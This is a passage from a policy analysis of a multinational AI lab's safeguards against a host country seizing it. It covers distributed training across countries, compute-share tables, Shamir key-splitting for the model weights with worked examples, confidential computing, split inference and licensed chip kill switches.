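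Developers have successfully trained models across distant data centers. Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of two to five gigabits a second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Its method used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronized training and matched the quality of training at one site. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-weight model on three continents with its chips busy 83% of the time, compared with 96% when they were all in the United States. OpenAI trained the much larger GPT-4.5 across several data centers, but one company controlled the whole project.

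Belfield's 2024 objection that a cluster spread across several countries would be less efficient is therefore weaker now, though nobody has publicly shown that these methods work for a frontier model trained by several governments on different continents. If the arrangement wasted 10% of the compute, the members could still afford it. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, so the waste would be about $660 million, or $132 million for each of five members.

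A system that can survive broken chips might also survive a seizure, but only if the partners plan for it. The host might hold the central synchronizer, so another member should keep a second one ready. The minimum number of sites must be low enough for training to continue without the largest host. The partners should also keep a copy of every site's training data elsewhere. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes another approach, which keeps the sites' models close together without synchronizing them exactly after every round. This approach handles communication failures better and might eventually make the lab less dependent on a central synchronizer.

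### Running the model is easier to split

Inference needs much less communication between countries than training does. Once each member has the weights, it can run the model on its own chips and serve its own ministries, even if every cable to the other members goes down. Its logs also stay in the country, where a foreign host cannot read them. The main loss after a seizure would be capacity. If one host had 20% of the inference chips, the other members would keep 80% of the capacity and would have to decide which users to serve first.

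The members should count inference chips as well as training chips when they balance compute among themselves. A host can use many of the inference chips for training, or run thousands of copies of the model on them to do research. If the members split the training centers equally but put most of the inference capacity in one country, that country could still quit the project and keep most of the lab's compute.

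### How much compute each side would have

A host with 20% of the lab's million chips would leave with 200,000, and its partners would keep the other 800,000. A host with 50% would have as many as its partners combined, and one with 70% would have more than twice as many. But the partners would lose much of their advantage if they stopped cooperating with each other. If all five members had equal shares, the defector would have as many chips as each of the others.

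Countries' own compute changes the result. Abecassis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

The table shows two versions of the example, each adding existing chips to the lab's million. The counts of existing chips are the blueprint's October 2025 figures, 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States and 79,000 for the rest of the G7. In the first version, five middle powers share the 79,000 equally. In the second, the United States is the host, and its four partners can use all 79,000. Both versions assume that the lab's chips are new and that each government can take control of the private chips in its country.

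| Host's share of the lab | Middle-power host against the rest | The United States against the rest |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | 216,000 to 863,000 | 1,279,000 to 879,000 |
| 50% | 516,000 to 563,000 | 1,579,000 to 579,000 |
| 70% | 716,000 to 363,000 | 1,779,000 to 379,000 |

A middle power with 20% of the lab would have a quarter as much compute as its former partners, and with half it would still be slightly behind them. The United States would be ahead in every row. With half of the lab, as "Intelsat for AGI" proposes, it would have 2.7 times as much compute as the others. The United States could repeat the four-month training run in about two and a half months, while the others would need almost seven.

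Moving more of the lab abroad would help, but not enough. Even if the United States hosted none of it, the partners would have 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, exactly what the United States already had on its own. To match it with a given American share of the lab, s, the lab would need this many H100-equivalents:

1,000,000 / (1 − 2s)

If a fifth of the lab's chips are in the United States, the lab needs about 1.7 million in total. If half are there, no lab is large enough. Every chip added abroad then comes with another in the United States, so building more does nothing to offset the American lead in chips outside the lab.

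Vannevar Bush, a member of Acheson's committee, raised the same problem in 1946. As Wu recounts, he pointed out that the United States had rapidly demobilized while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so giving up the atomic monopoly in one step would leave the Soviets in the stronger position. Dividing the shared plants fairly does not produce a balance if one side has much more of something else that matters.

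The American lead is probably larger than the table shows. The October 2025 figures come from a database of known AI supercomputers, which misses many machines, and companies have built a great deal since then. If national compute everywhere had tripled while the lab stayed the same size, the United States would have five times as much as its partners after seizing half of the lab. The partners could narrow the gap by also building outside the lab. The European Union has planned five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialized chips each by 2027. If each chip equaled one H100 and the partners could use them all, the American lead in the original figures would fall from 2.7 times to about 1.5 times.

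A treaty that gave each member the same number of data centers could leave them with very unequal shares of compute, because sites differ greatly in capacity. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. China would help the partners only a little if it joined them against a defecting United States. If the United States held half of the lab, it would still have almost twice as much compute as China and the partners combined, based on the October 2025 figures.

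### What the split does to the decision rule

Sole control was worth 300 when one host had everything. Suppose this value falls in proportion to the host's share of all the compute available to the members after the break, both inside and outside the lab. The other values in the worked example don't change, so staying in the project is still worth 100.

| Host's share of the lab | Value of seizing to a middle power | Value of seizing to the United States |
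|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | −2 | 92 |
| 50% | 65 | 126 |
| 70% | 109 | 148 |

On these assumptions, a host will seize the data centers on its territory if it would then have more than 62.5% of the combined compute. Splitting the lab in half is enough to deter a middle power, and an equal five-way split makes seizure worthless to it. The United States would still gain by seizing if it hosted half of the lab. If it hosted a fifth, it would be slightly better off staying, but a small fall in the value of membership or in the expected penalties could change that.

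The proportional rule may be too optimistic. If a modest lead in compute quickly became a decisive lead in capability, the side with more compute might get most of the 300. An American seizure could then be worth as much as 190, even with only a fifth of the lab in the United States. The equal split would still restrain a middle power, because it would have far less compute than the others and could not expect to win the race unless they stopped working together after the seizure.

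For a lab led by the United States, splitting the sites therefore mainly limits the partners' losses. They would keep the latest model and enough chips to use it, which is much better than losing access to a central service overnight, but they could not count on the split to prevent a seizure. For a lab of middle powers, splitting the sites may be the strongest single safeguard, provided that the host cannot get help from the United States or China. If the host could get that help, its ally's compute would add to its own.

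### More sites mean more places to attack

The main drawback of splitting the lab is weaker security. Every site that trains with DiLoCo has a full copy of the model, and so does every member that runs the finished model. If each site had a 2% chance of losing the weights to a spy in a given year, and the risks were independent, five sites would have a 9.6% chance of at least one theft, and nine sites would have a 16.6% chance. Spies would also look for the weakest site, so the real risk could be higher. Forethought concedes in its note that adding more actors could make information security harder.

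In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, stole centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons program. Urenco's partners had protected one another against the loss of a plant, but spreading the work among countries and contractors gave outsiders more chances to learn how the plants worked. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would have an easier job than Khan had, because the weights are already a finished product. Splitting the model so that no site holds all of it could reduce the risk of theft, but it would also make each site less able to continue alone.

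A distributed training run is also easier to sabotage from inside. Reddy found that even one wrong bit in a million could end a run if the errors fell in the values that set the scale of each update. Ordinary checks can catch accidental damage on the cable, but they would not catch a harmful update that a host prepared deliberately and sent correctly. The partners would need to test what each site sends before adding it to the shared model, and keep old versions of the model so they could restore one from before the damage.

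Several sites also cost more than one. Each needs its own security force, technicians, spare parts and backup power, and some will be in countries where construction is slow. An 18-month delay would reduce a site's value by about 8%, by the Carnegie model's estimate. If half of the lab were delayed that long, the whole lab would lose about 4% of its value, compared with 5.5% if all of it were delayed by a year. Splitting the lab can therefore lose less value than moving all of it to a slow but safer host.

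Splitting the data centers among more members helps only up to a point. In the worked example, two equal sites are enough to make seizure unattractive to a middle power, but if the sites became unequal, one host would have a majority. With three sites, any two hosts could leave together with two-thirds of the lab. With four, two hosts would have only half, and with five they would have 40%. Each additional site after that lowers the largest share by less and adds another full copy of the weights for spies to steal. For a lab of middle powers, four or five large sites seem a sensible compromise. Other members could hold a share of the votes and run the finished model at home without taking part in the training.

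## Dividing the keys to the model weights

Extra copies of a model help spies only if the spies can read them. The members can encrypt the weights and divide the key so that no single government has all of it. A host that seized the storage would then get a file it couldn't read without the rest of the key. This protects a stored model very well but a running model much less, because the weights have to be decrypted before chips can calculate with them.

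### How to divide a key

The standard method for dividing a key comes from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979). The paper begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their papers so that the cabinet opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Nine governments with the same rule would need 126 locks and 56 keys each. Shamir's method uses school algebra instead of locks.

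The lab encrypts the whole weights file with a standard cipher, using one random number as the key. It then treats the key as a point on a curve and gives each member a different point on that curve, called a share. In a 2-of-3 scheme, the curve is a straight line, so any two of the three members can recover the key by combining their shares. One member alone can't, because a single point doesn't determine a line.

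Suppose the key is 11. The lab does all its arithmetic modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. It picks a random slope, say 4, and calculates the shares from the line q(x) = 11 + 4x.

| Member | Calculation | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---:|
| A | 11 + 4 × 1 = 15 | 15 |
| B | 11 + 4 × 2 = 19 | 2 |
| C | 11 + 4 × 3 = 23 | 6 |

The lab hands out the shares, then erases the key and the slope. To recover the key, A and B first find the slope by subtracting A's share from B's, which gives 2 − 15 = −13, or 4 modulo 17. They then take one step back from A's share to get the key, 15 − 4 = 11. B and C get the same key by taking two steps back from B's share, since 2 − 8 = −6, which is also 11 modulo 17.

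From its own share, member A knows only that the key and the slope add up to 15. If the key were 0, the slope would be 15. If the key were 1, the slope would be 14, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the 17 possible keys. Because the lab chose the slope at random, A's share leaves every key as likely as it was before, and a faster computer would not help. The same holds for larger groups. A k-of-n scheme uses a curve that takes k points to determine, and any k − 1 points fit every possible key equally well. A real key has around 10^77 possible values instead of 17. The cipher that protects the file has no such guarantee, so a codebreaker would attack the cipher instead.

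Each share is as long as the secret it protects, so if the lab divided the weights this way, every member would have to store a terabyte. A share of a typical key is 32 bytes, which fits on a card in a safe. The members can then put complete encrypted copies of the model wherever they like. Cutting the weights file into pieces would be much worse, since each holder could read its own piece and losing one piece would ruin the model.

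Whoever creates the key could still secretly keep it, and the obvious place to create it is the host's data center. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates a way to prevent this on a small medical model. Three sites build a joint public key together, and each keeps its own secret share. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but decryption takes a partial result from every site, so nobody ever has the whole secret. Other versions of the scheme need only some of the sites to decrypt. A training site could then save an encrypted copy of the model every hour without asking anyone, and would need the other members only to decrypt a copy.

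### Six of nine founders

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" proposes a scheme of this kind. "If technically feasible", the founders could decrypt the weights only when two-thirds of them agree. With nine founders, six must agree and any four can block. The United States would need five partners to decrypt a stored model. The five members of the Five Eyes would need one more founder, either the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany, and could not decrypt it if all four refused.

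The rule would also let the other partners carry on if the United States seized its half of the lab. Any six of the other eight founders could still decrypt the model, provided they had an encrypted copy outside America. Every founder should therefore store the complete encrypted file as well as its share of the key.

This works only if members hold equal shares, though they can still divide votes and profits according to money. Shamir's method can give some holders more shares than others, such as three for a company's president and one for each ordinary executive, and a government that pays for half the project might ask for extra shares too. Suppose the founders issued 100 shares in line with the votes and set the threshold at 67. The United States would have 52 and would need only 15 more, which the other eight founders would hold between them. Everyone else together would have 48, so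 they could never open the model without the United States, and their encrypted copies would be worthless after a seizure.

The draft treaty attached to the proposal doesn't mention the divided key or list key custody among the major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes. With 52% of the votes, the United States could presumably change the arrangement by itself. The treaty should therefore specify who holds the parts of the key and how many parts are needed to unlock the weights, and require the founders' consent to change either.

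A threshold scheme also works regardless of how the host got the shares, so a share that an ally handed over under threat would still help decrypt the model. Coercion produced a valid authorization in 1939, when Czechoslovakia's central bank signed an order to transfer its gold while the country was under occupation.

### A dual key for the United States and China

Two rivals could use a 2-of-2 scheme, often called a dual key, in which both must consent, as the United States and Britain once did with nuclear missiles. If the key is 11, the lab picks a random number for one side, say 9, and gives the other side the difference, 2. Neither side can learn anything about the key from its own number.

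Each government gets a complete veto over the stored model, which is probably the least that either would accept. But if either share is lost, the model can never be read again. If each side had a 2% chance a year of losing its share or permanently refusing to use it, the model would have about an 18% chance of becoming unreadable within five years. Each government can keep spare copies of its share, or divide it again among three of its own agencies so that any two can reconstruct it. These measures protect against fires and the deaths of officials, but not against refusal, and a government that was falling behind might refuse just to deprive the other of the model.

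If a neutral country held a third share, and any two of the three shares could decrypt the weights, one great power's refusal would no longer block access. But either great power could then open the model with the neutral country's help, and would have a strong reason to bribe or threaten it. The two sides could make this harder by dividing the third share among five neutral countries and requiring any three of them to act together. A great power would then have to win over three governments, and would probably have trouble doing so in secret.

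### How high to set the threshold

A high threshold makes it harder for a host to collect enough shares, but makes it more likely that accidents or quarrels will lock everyone out. Suppose the five governments in the worked example each have one share. The host holds its own share and has a 10% chance of stealing or extorting each of the other four. When the partners want to open the model without the host, each partner is able and willing to help 90% of the time.

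| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that the host gets enough | Chance that the four partners can open the model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 34% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0% |

Three is the sensible choice here. It also follows Shamir's suggestion of requiring a bare majority of shares, which withstands the loss of just under half the shares and the theft of just under half. Forethought's requirement of six shares out of nine protects better against seizure than against loss, since it withstands five thefts but only three losses.

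With nine key holders instead of five, a threshold of six, and the same assumptions, the host's chance of opening the model falls to 0.04%, and the other eight founders' chance of opening it without the host rises to 96%. Adding key holders is also much safer and easier than adding data centers. Each new data center gives spies another copy of the model to attack, whereas even a member with no machines can keep a 32-byte key share in a vault. The percentages are too optimistic, though, because they treat the risks as independent, and a war or an American pressure campaign would affect several allies at once.

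When a member leaves, the others can replace their shares without changing the key by drawing a new curve that starts from the same number. If the slope in the small example changes from 4 to 9, the new shares are 3, 12 and 4. A departing member who combined the old share of 15 with B's new share of 12 would get 1 instead of 11. Replacing shares regularly also protects against a spy who steals them one at a time over several years, because shares from before and after a replacement can't be combined to recover the key.

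But the old shares can still be combined with one another. Shamir points out that a share is gone only when its holder can no longer access it, and nobody can prove that a government has destroyed its share. If enough former and current members kept their old shares, they could recover the key. The lab would then have to encrypt the model again under a new key and track down every copy of the old file, which would be difficult because it had deliberately spread them around the world.

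The treaty also needs to set a threshold for each possible number of members. A threshold of six is two-thirds of nine members, but if two founders left and it stayed at six, six of the remaining seven would have to agree.

### Lessons from the internet's root key

Since 2010, the internet has used shared custody to protect the key at the top of the digital signature system that lets computers check that the address they received for a website is genuine. ICANN manages the key through an affiliate, and IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers, from separate organizations, to switch on the hardware that holds it. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by one of the outside representatives, explains that this hardware never connects to a network and can destroy the key if it detects tampering.

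The officers meet at formal ceremonies, normally every three months, to sign the next set of keys. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the annotated script, machine logs and footage from three cameras for the August 2026 ceremony, all online. The staff had also prepared signatures that would let them back out of a key change already under way, and they kept the next day free in case something went wrong. A joint lab could copy most of this, but it would want to show the footage only to its members.

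In 2020 the scheme nearly failed twice. The day before the February ceremony in California, staff could not open a safe. A locksmith spent two days drilling into it (a participant's account in APNIC, *Drilling for the KSK*, 2020), and the ceremony took place three days late. Then the pandemic closed borders, so four outside representatives sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN's staff, who acted in their place in April (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). The staff signed enough keys for nine months instead of the usual three (The Register, 2020). Without a ceremony, the checks would have begun to fail in July (Domain Incite, 2020).

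The system got through the emergency because its schedule had months of slack. A joint lab would have much less if it needed the shares every time it restarted the model. The system required three outsiders to take part so that the operator could not act alone, but under the April arrangement the operator's own staff held four of the outsiders' keys. Everyone agreed to this, and it was probably the right decision, but a host that wanted to seize a lab could propose the same thing during a crisis. The treaty should therefore forbid the host and the operator from holding another member's share, even for a day.

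Location is a bigger weakness. The backup site is in Virginia, according to ICANN's *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020), so both facilities are in the United States, as are the safes that hold the officers' credentials. The police could get into a safe in two days, as a locksmith can. An earlier American proposal, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have split the key among several operators. With the operators in different countries, that would have been closer to what a joint lab needs.

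The devices that store keys also need replacing. CircleID's *The 2024–2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that ICANN created a new root key in 2023 but had to retire it because the devices holding it had reached the end of their support. Governments that keep key shares in a vault for ten years should expect to move them to new devices at least once.

### Why a running model is exposed

The root key never has to leave its box, because the box does the signing. A frontier model is too big to run inside such a box, so the lab has to load the weights onto many chips, which read them for every word the model produces. The weights must be decrypted during use, which *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND, the security company Irregular and others, lists among the main reasons why ordinary defenses are not enough. A host that seizes the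 building while the model is running still has to get the weights out of the machines it controls, but it doesn't need anyone's share of the key to do that.

The host may not need to do that at first. Once the members have released the key and the chips have loaded the model, nobody has to request the key again until the next restart. A host that keeps the power on can keep using the model, and the partners can stop it only if the chips have locks.

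Training is harder to protect than inference. If each chip fails about once a year, as the Google team assumed in its simulations, a million-chip lab loses one roughly every half minute. Some failures will force a site to reload a saved copy of the model. Nine governments can't hold a ceremony each time, so they would have to store their key shares on servers that respond automatically. Those servers would need a way to distinguish a legitimate data center from one that the host has just taken over.

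### Confidential computing

The best available answer is confidential computing, a set of chip features that keep data encrypted from the owner of the machine even while the machine processes it. The chips start in a protected mode and produce a signed statement of which software they are running, a step called attestation. Each member's server checks the signature, confirms that the members approved that version of the software, and sends its share of the key to the chips' protected area. The software there combines the shares and decrypts the weights. The host supplies power and cooling, and in principle sees only encrypted traffic.

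A small version of this shared control has already worked, though neither side was trying to break in. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK AI Safety Institute supplied secret biology questions. The model and the questions went into a protected area where neither side could see the other's material, and the test then took less than two hours.

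Confidential computing now reduces performance only modestly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured losses on Nvidia's B200 chips of about 1–3% for inference in a well-configured system and 10–13% for training. Poor configurations lost 30–40%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found losses of 4–8% on the older H100. At the B200's training rate, a four-month run would take about two weeks longer. The delay could be greater for a frontier run, because Asad and Grunseid tested a single machine with eight chips and did not measure traffic between machines. They also work for a company that sells confidential AI.

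The price and speed of the protection don't show whether it would hold against a government. Asad and Grunseid assumed the security and measured only its cost. In 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access broke some confidential-computing hardware, and a host country has unlimited physical access. Gekker and colleagues write that such systems were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. Even the most advanced systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

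Attestation also depends on the manufacturer, which signs to confirm that the chip is genuine. In the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, the manufacturers are Intel and Nvidia, both American. A Dutch government that seized a data center could not order either company to do anything. The US government could at least try to make them vouch for software that the partners had never approved. Confidential computing therefore protects a lab better against a middle-power host than against the United States, and unfortunately the same is true of splitting the data centers.

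Gekker and colleagues propose a sturdier device called a secure weight module. It would store the weights and run the model inside one tamper-resistant enclosure, with no general-purpose software and only a very narrow channel for questions and answers. They think a complete version is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against states would take between 18 months and four years. The module would run only finished models, so the weights would still be exposed during training.

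The protection need not be perfect to deter a seizure. In the worked example, the chips are worth 100 to the host without the model and 300 with it. If q is the host's chance of extracting the weights, seizing is worth

0.8 × (100 + 200q) − 50 = 30 + 160q

Staying is worth 100, so the host does better by staying as long as q is below about 44%. But if denying the model to the others is worth another 50 to the host, the limit falls to 12.5%. If the next model is worth 900 together with the chips, the limit is about 11% even if denial is worth nothing. Nobody has published a good estimate of q for a state with its own chip engineers and several months to work. Partners should assume q is high for the United States or China, and perhaps moderate for a smaller host.

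### Computing without ever joining the key

In theory, the members could avoid the problem by using secure multi-party computation, which runs the model without ever decrypting the weights. Suppose one weight is 5, and the lab splits it into 12 for one country and −7 for another. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, each country multiplies its own share, getting 36 and −21. These add up to 15, the right answer, and neither country has seen the weight. Real systems use modular arithmetic, as Shamir's method does, so that a single share reveals nothing about the weight.

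Some steps in a model are much harder. A common one changes negative numbers to zero, but neither country can tell from its own share whether the total is negative. To find out, the two have to exchange messages an enormous number of times for every token (a word or part of a word). An alternative, homomorphic encryption, calculates directly on encrypted data and needs far fewer messages but much more computing.

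*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems of these kinds. The largest model that anyone had run with full protection had 13 billion weights, a record that has stood since 2024, while the largest public models have more than a trillion. One system reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the model. For full protection at that size, Das and colleagues project that the fastest method would take about two minutes per token and move 58 gigabytes of data, so a 500-token answer would take 16 hours. The other methods would take from about eight minutes to about four hours per token, with the lower figure assuming that the system handles 32 questions at once.

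Private inference is getting faster, but far too slowly to close that gap soon. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made the previous best system of its type 1.24 to 1.5 times faster. Das and colleagues put the overhead of private inference at a thousand to a hundred thousand times that of ordinary inference, so catching up would take roughly 17 to 28 successive speedups of 1.5 times. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) reports predictions in under ten milliseconds, but from a small model built for the purpose, and the network already accounts for most of the remaining time. A network across several countries would be slower.

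Both of those systems hide the user's question and normally treat the weights as public, whereas a joint lab needs to hide the weights. Ma and colleagues also assume that the two parties follow the rules and don't collude. The members can't rely on a host to follow the rules during a seizure, and protection against cheating takes more computation. For now the members can use these methods to manage keys, or perhaps to run a small and very sensitive model, but not to run the lab's main one.

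### Splitting the model's layers among countries

An approach that takes fewer resources is to give each country some of the model's layers, the stages of calculation that every token passes through. With 100 layers and five countries, the first country would run layers 1 to 20 and send its results to the second, and so on. Those results are only tens of kilobytes per token. Over 1,000-kilometer links, five hops would add about 25 milliseconds per token, which allows up to 40 tokens a second for one user. Over 10,000-kilometer links, the limit would be about four tokens a second, which is slow but usable. The chips could serve other users in the meantime.

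Each host can still read its own fifth of the model, which weakens the protection. It could try to train replacements for the missing layers, which would probably cost less than training a whole model, though nobody knows how much less for a frontier model. The results passed between countries also leak information. Das and colleagues note that researchers have reconstructed users' inputs from such results, and have recovered weights from systems that used shuffling to hide them.

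Any host can also stop the whole model by switching off its part. The members could store each part in two countries so that the model would survive the loss of any one country, but then each of the five would have two-fifths of the weights. The distributed training described earlier also puts a full copy of the weights at every training site, so split inference helps only if those sites keep no readable copy afterwards.

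Split inference is most practical as a second barrier. If each country ran its layers under confidential computing, a host that broke the hardware's protections would still have only part of a model. Split inference also slows the service, so its value depends on how much the members distrust their largest host. It probably isn't worth using for a lab of middle powers that splits its data centers evenly among them.

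### Copies, backups and rebuilding the model

Dividing the key protects the weights only if the lab controls every unencrypted copy. Training leaves many such copies: saved versions from earlier in the run, test copies, versions adapted for particular ministries, and smaller models trained to imitate the main one. Anyone who obtained a forgotten copy from an ordinary server could use it without any of the governments' shares of the key. The lab should encrypt every version as it saves it, keep a list of every machine that has ever loaded the weights, and have engineers from several members check the list.

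A readable copy of the weights would be useful even to a host with few chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) distinguishes between depending on a foreign service and having a model that a country can run under its own control. It cites Moonshot's deployment guidance for its Kimi K3 model, which recommends clusters of 64 or more AI chips. Almost any government could find that many, though it would need far more to serve a whole country.

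This conflicts with the previous safeguard. Giving every member a readable copy prevents a host from cutting the others off, but it makes a divided key pointless. Belfield's option of transferring the model to licensed companies in each country has the same effect. For middle powers with similar amounts of compute, readable copies may be better, because no member could do much more with the model than the others. When the United States is the host, its extra chips would let it do far more, so its partners have a stronger reason to keep the weights locked. They should store encrypted copies in every member country and set the number of key shares needed to open them low enough that they don't need the United States. That protects them against being cut off, provided enough of them agree quickly.

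Encryption can't stop a host from using the model's answers to copy it. Gekker and colleagues explain that someone with access can train a second model on the first one's outputs, and that preventing this is still an open problem for many uses. A host is normally also a member, so it is entitled to ask the model questions. The lab can limit how much any one government asks and watch for unusual patterns, but even an imperfect copy can be useful.

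A host with the chips, the code and the training data could train the model again. In the worked example, this would take four months with all one million chips, and longer with fewer. The host could also skip most of the failed experiments that preceded the first training run. A divided key may therefore delay a host that has everything else by only a few months. The partners can lengthen the delay by dividing the training data as well. In distributed training, each site works on its own part of the data, so no host needs to store the full set, and the partners can encrypt the backups under the same divided key. The code is harder to withhold because the host's own engineers helped to write it.

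If the plan bans frontier training elsewhere, the rebuilt model would still be the best in the world, unless the other members had opened their own copy and used those months to build a better model.

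## Kill switches and locks on the chips

A divided key can't stop a model that is already running or prevent a host from using the chips to train a new one. To do either, the partners need a kill switch, which lets people outside the building disable or destroy the chips inside it. There are several designs, and the simplest would probably fail in a seizure.

### How to stop a chip from outside

With a remote off signal, the chips run until the partners send a message telling them to stop. The partners could send it within a minute, and a network failure would not stop the chips, because they keep working when they receive nothing. But the host controls the land that the network cables cross, so it can cut the cables before its police reach the gate, and the chips will keep working for it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, rejects off signals because nobody can reliably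 send one to chips that are offline, physically shielded and perhaps in an unknown place.

A chip with an expiring license works only while it has recent permission, so a host that cuts the cable also cuts off the next permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses as temporary passwords, each of which unlocks a set amount of work. When the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows down until the operator gets a new license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue the licenses, which would let it pause large training runs on chips that companies had already installed.

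In Petrie's design, each chip contains thousands of tiny security circuits. Each circuit controls something simple that the chip can't do without, such as part of its addition or the routing of its data. To get a license, a circuit generates a long random number, which the operator sends to the license issuer. The issuer signs the number with a secret key and sends back the signature, which serves as the license. The circuit checks the signature against a public key in its wiring and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the circuit stops working. The host can't reuse an old license, because it matches an old number. It also can't steal the secret key from the chip, because the key isn't stored there.

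Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. Computer security normally favors the attacker, who needs to find only one weakness. Here the attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits, on every chip, without damaging the chip.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If the host unplugged the chips to move them to an army base, or cut the power to put pressure on the partners, the chips wouldn't work when the power was restored.

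The length of the license determines how much use the host gets from seized chips before they stop. With weekly licenses, a host that seized the chips just after a renewal could run them for seven days. That is only 6% of a four-month training run, but a week with a finished frontier model could be enough to do serious harm. A license that limits the number of operations should also have an expiry date, because otherwise the host could make it last longer by running the chips slowly. Scher and Thiergart consider both kinds of limit.

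Petrie uses rough figures of a million chips, a thousand circuits per chip, and two licenses per circuit per day. That comes to two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. As with the key to the weights, each member's server would have to respond automatically until an official told it to stop.

Physical destruction is the most drastic design. The partners could install charges near the chips, or fuses inside them that burn out when triggered. Triggering either would permanently deprive both the partners and the host of the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, a million chips would cost $30 billion. Like an order to switch the chips off, an order to destroy them would need a cable, unless someone on the site could give it or the device reacted to tampering automatically.

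The partners could also use licenses to make the loss permanent. If they destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would stop when their allowance ran out and nobody could restart them. Petrie treats the loss of the keys as a danger and recommends keeping backups in several places. But partners who had given up hope of recovering the site could destroy the keys deliberately to disable the chips, and the host couldn't block this by cutting a cable.

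None of these designs protects a readable copy of the weights, which the host could run on other chips. In the worked example, the weights are worth 50 to the host without the chips. If r is the chance that the lock holds, seizing is worth

0.8 × (300 × (1 − r) + 50r) − 50 = 190 − 200r

Staying is worth 100 to the host, so the lock deters it if the lock has more than a 45% chance of holding. That threshold rises to 70% if denying the model to the others is worth another 50. If the next model triples the value of everything on the site, the threshold is 95%, even when denial is worth nothing.

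### What exists in late 2026

Petrie's off-switch exists only as a design, and it would have to be built into new chips. He meant it mainly to stop a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion. His more ambitious goal was for it to withstand a government openly tampering with the chips, which is what a joint lab would need.

A quicker option is to change the firmware, the basic software that starts and controls a chip. Scher and Thiergart think this may make licenses possible on current AI chips, and that someone could carry the licenses on a physical drive to a site with no internet connection. Petrie proposed a firmware version before his hardware design, but he now warns that a skilled attacker with physical access might need to defeat only one part of the firmware version. Licensing is an ordinary commercial practice. Intel, for example, has sold server processors with extra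 features that stayed off until the customer bought a license.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes putting kill switches in them. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator demanded documents about a supposed backdoor in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*. Nvidia replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. In September 2026 it announced a hardware "kill switch" called Sentry, which can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds when the agent crosses a security boundary (Lacsina 2026, *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*). But Sentry would not stop a host country from using the chips.

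American lawmakers have concentrated on locating chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that let the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, which could be as simple as periodic inspections, and gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

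The chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text of the annual defense bill, released on December 8, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips.

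Tracking would do little for a joint lab, because everyone would already know where a seized data center is. The committee's version also covered only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. It would require a security mechanism approved by Washington on chips in the Netherlands but not on chips in Texas, which is the opposite of what partners who mainly fear an American seizure would want.

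The US government could try to make an American manufacturer bypass a firmware lock, just as it could with confidential computing. Petrie's design is safer here because the public key is part of the chip's wiring and no later update can change it. The partners would still have to trust the factory or, as Petrie suggests, take apart a random sample of finished chips to check them. They should therefore plan to require the lock in their order for a future generation of chips, and have their own engineers review the design.

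### Who can stop the lab, and who can blackmail it

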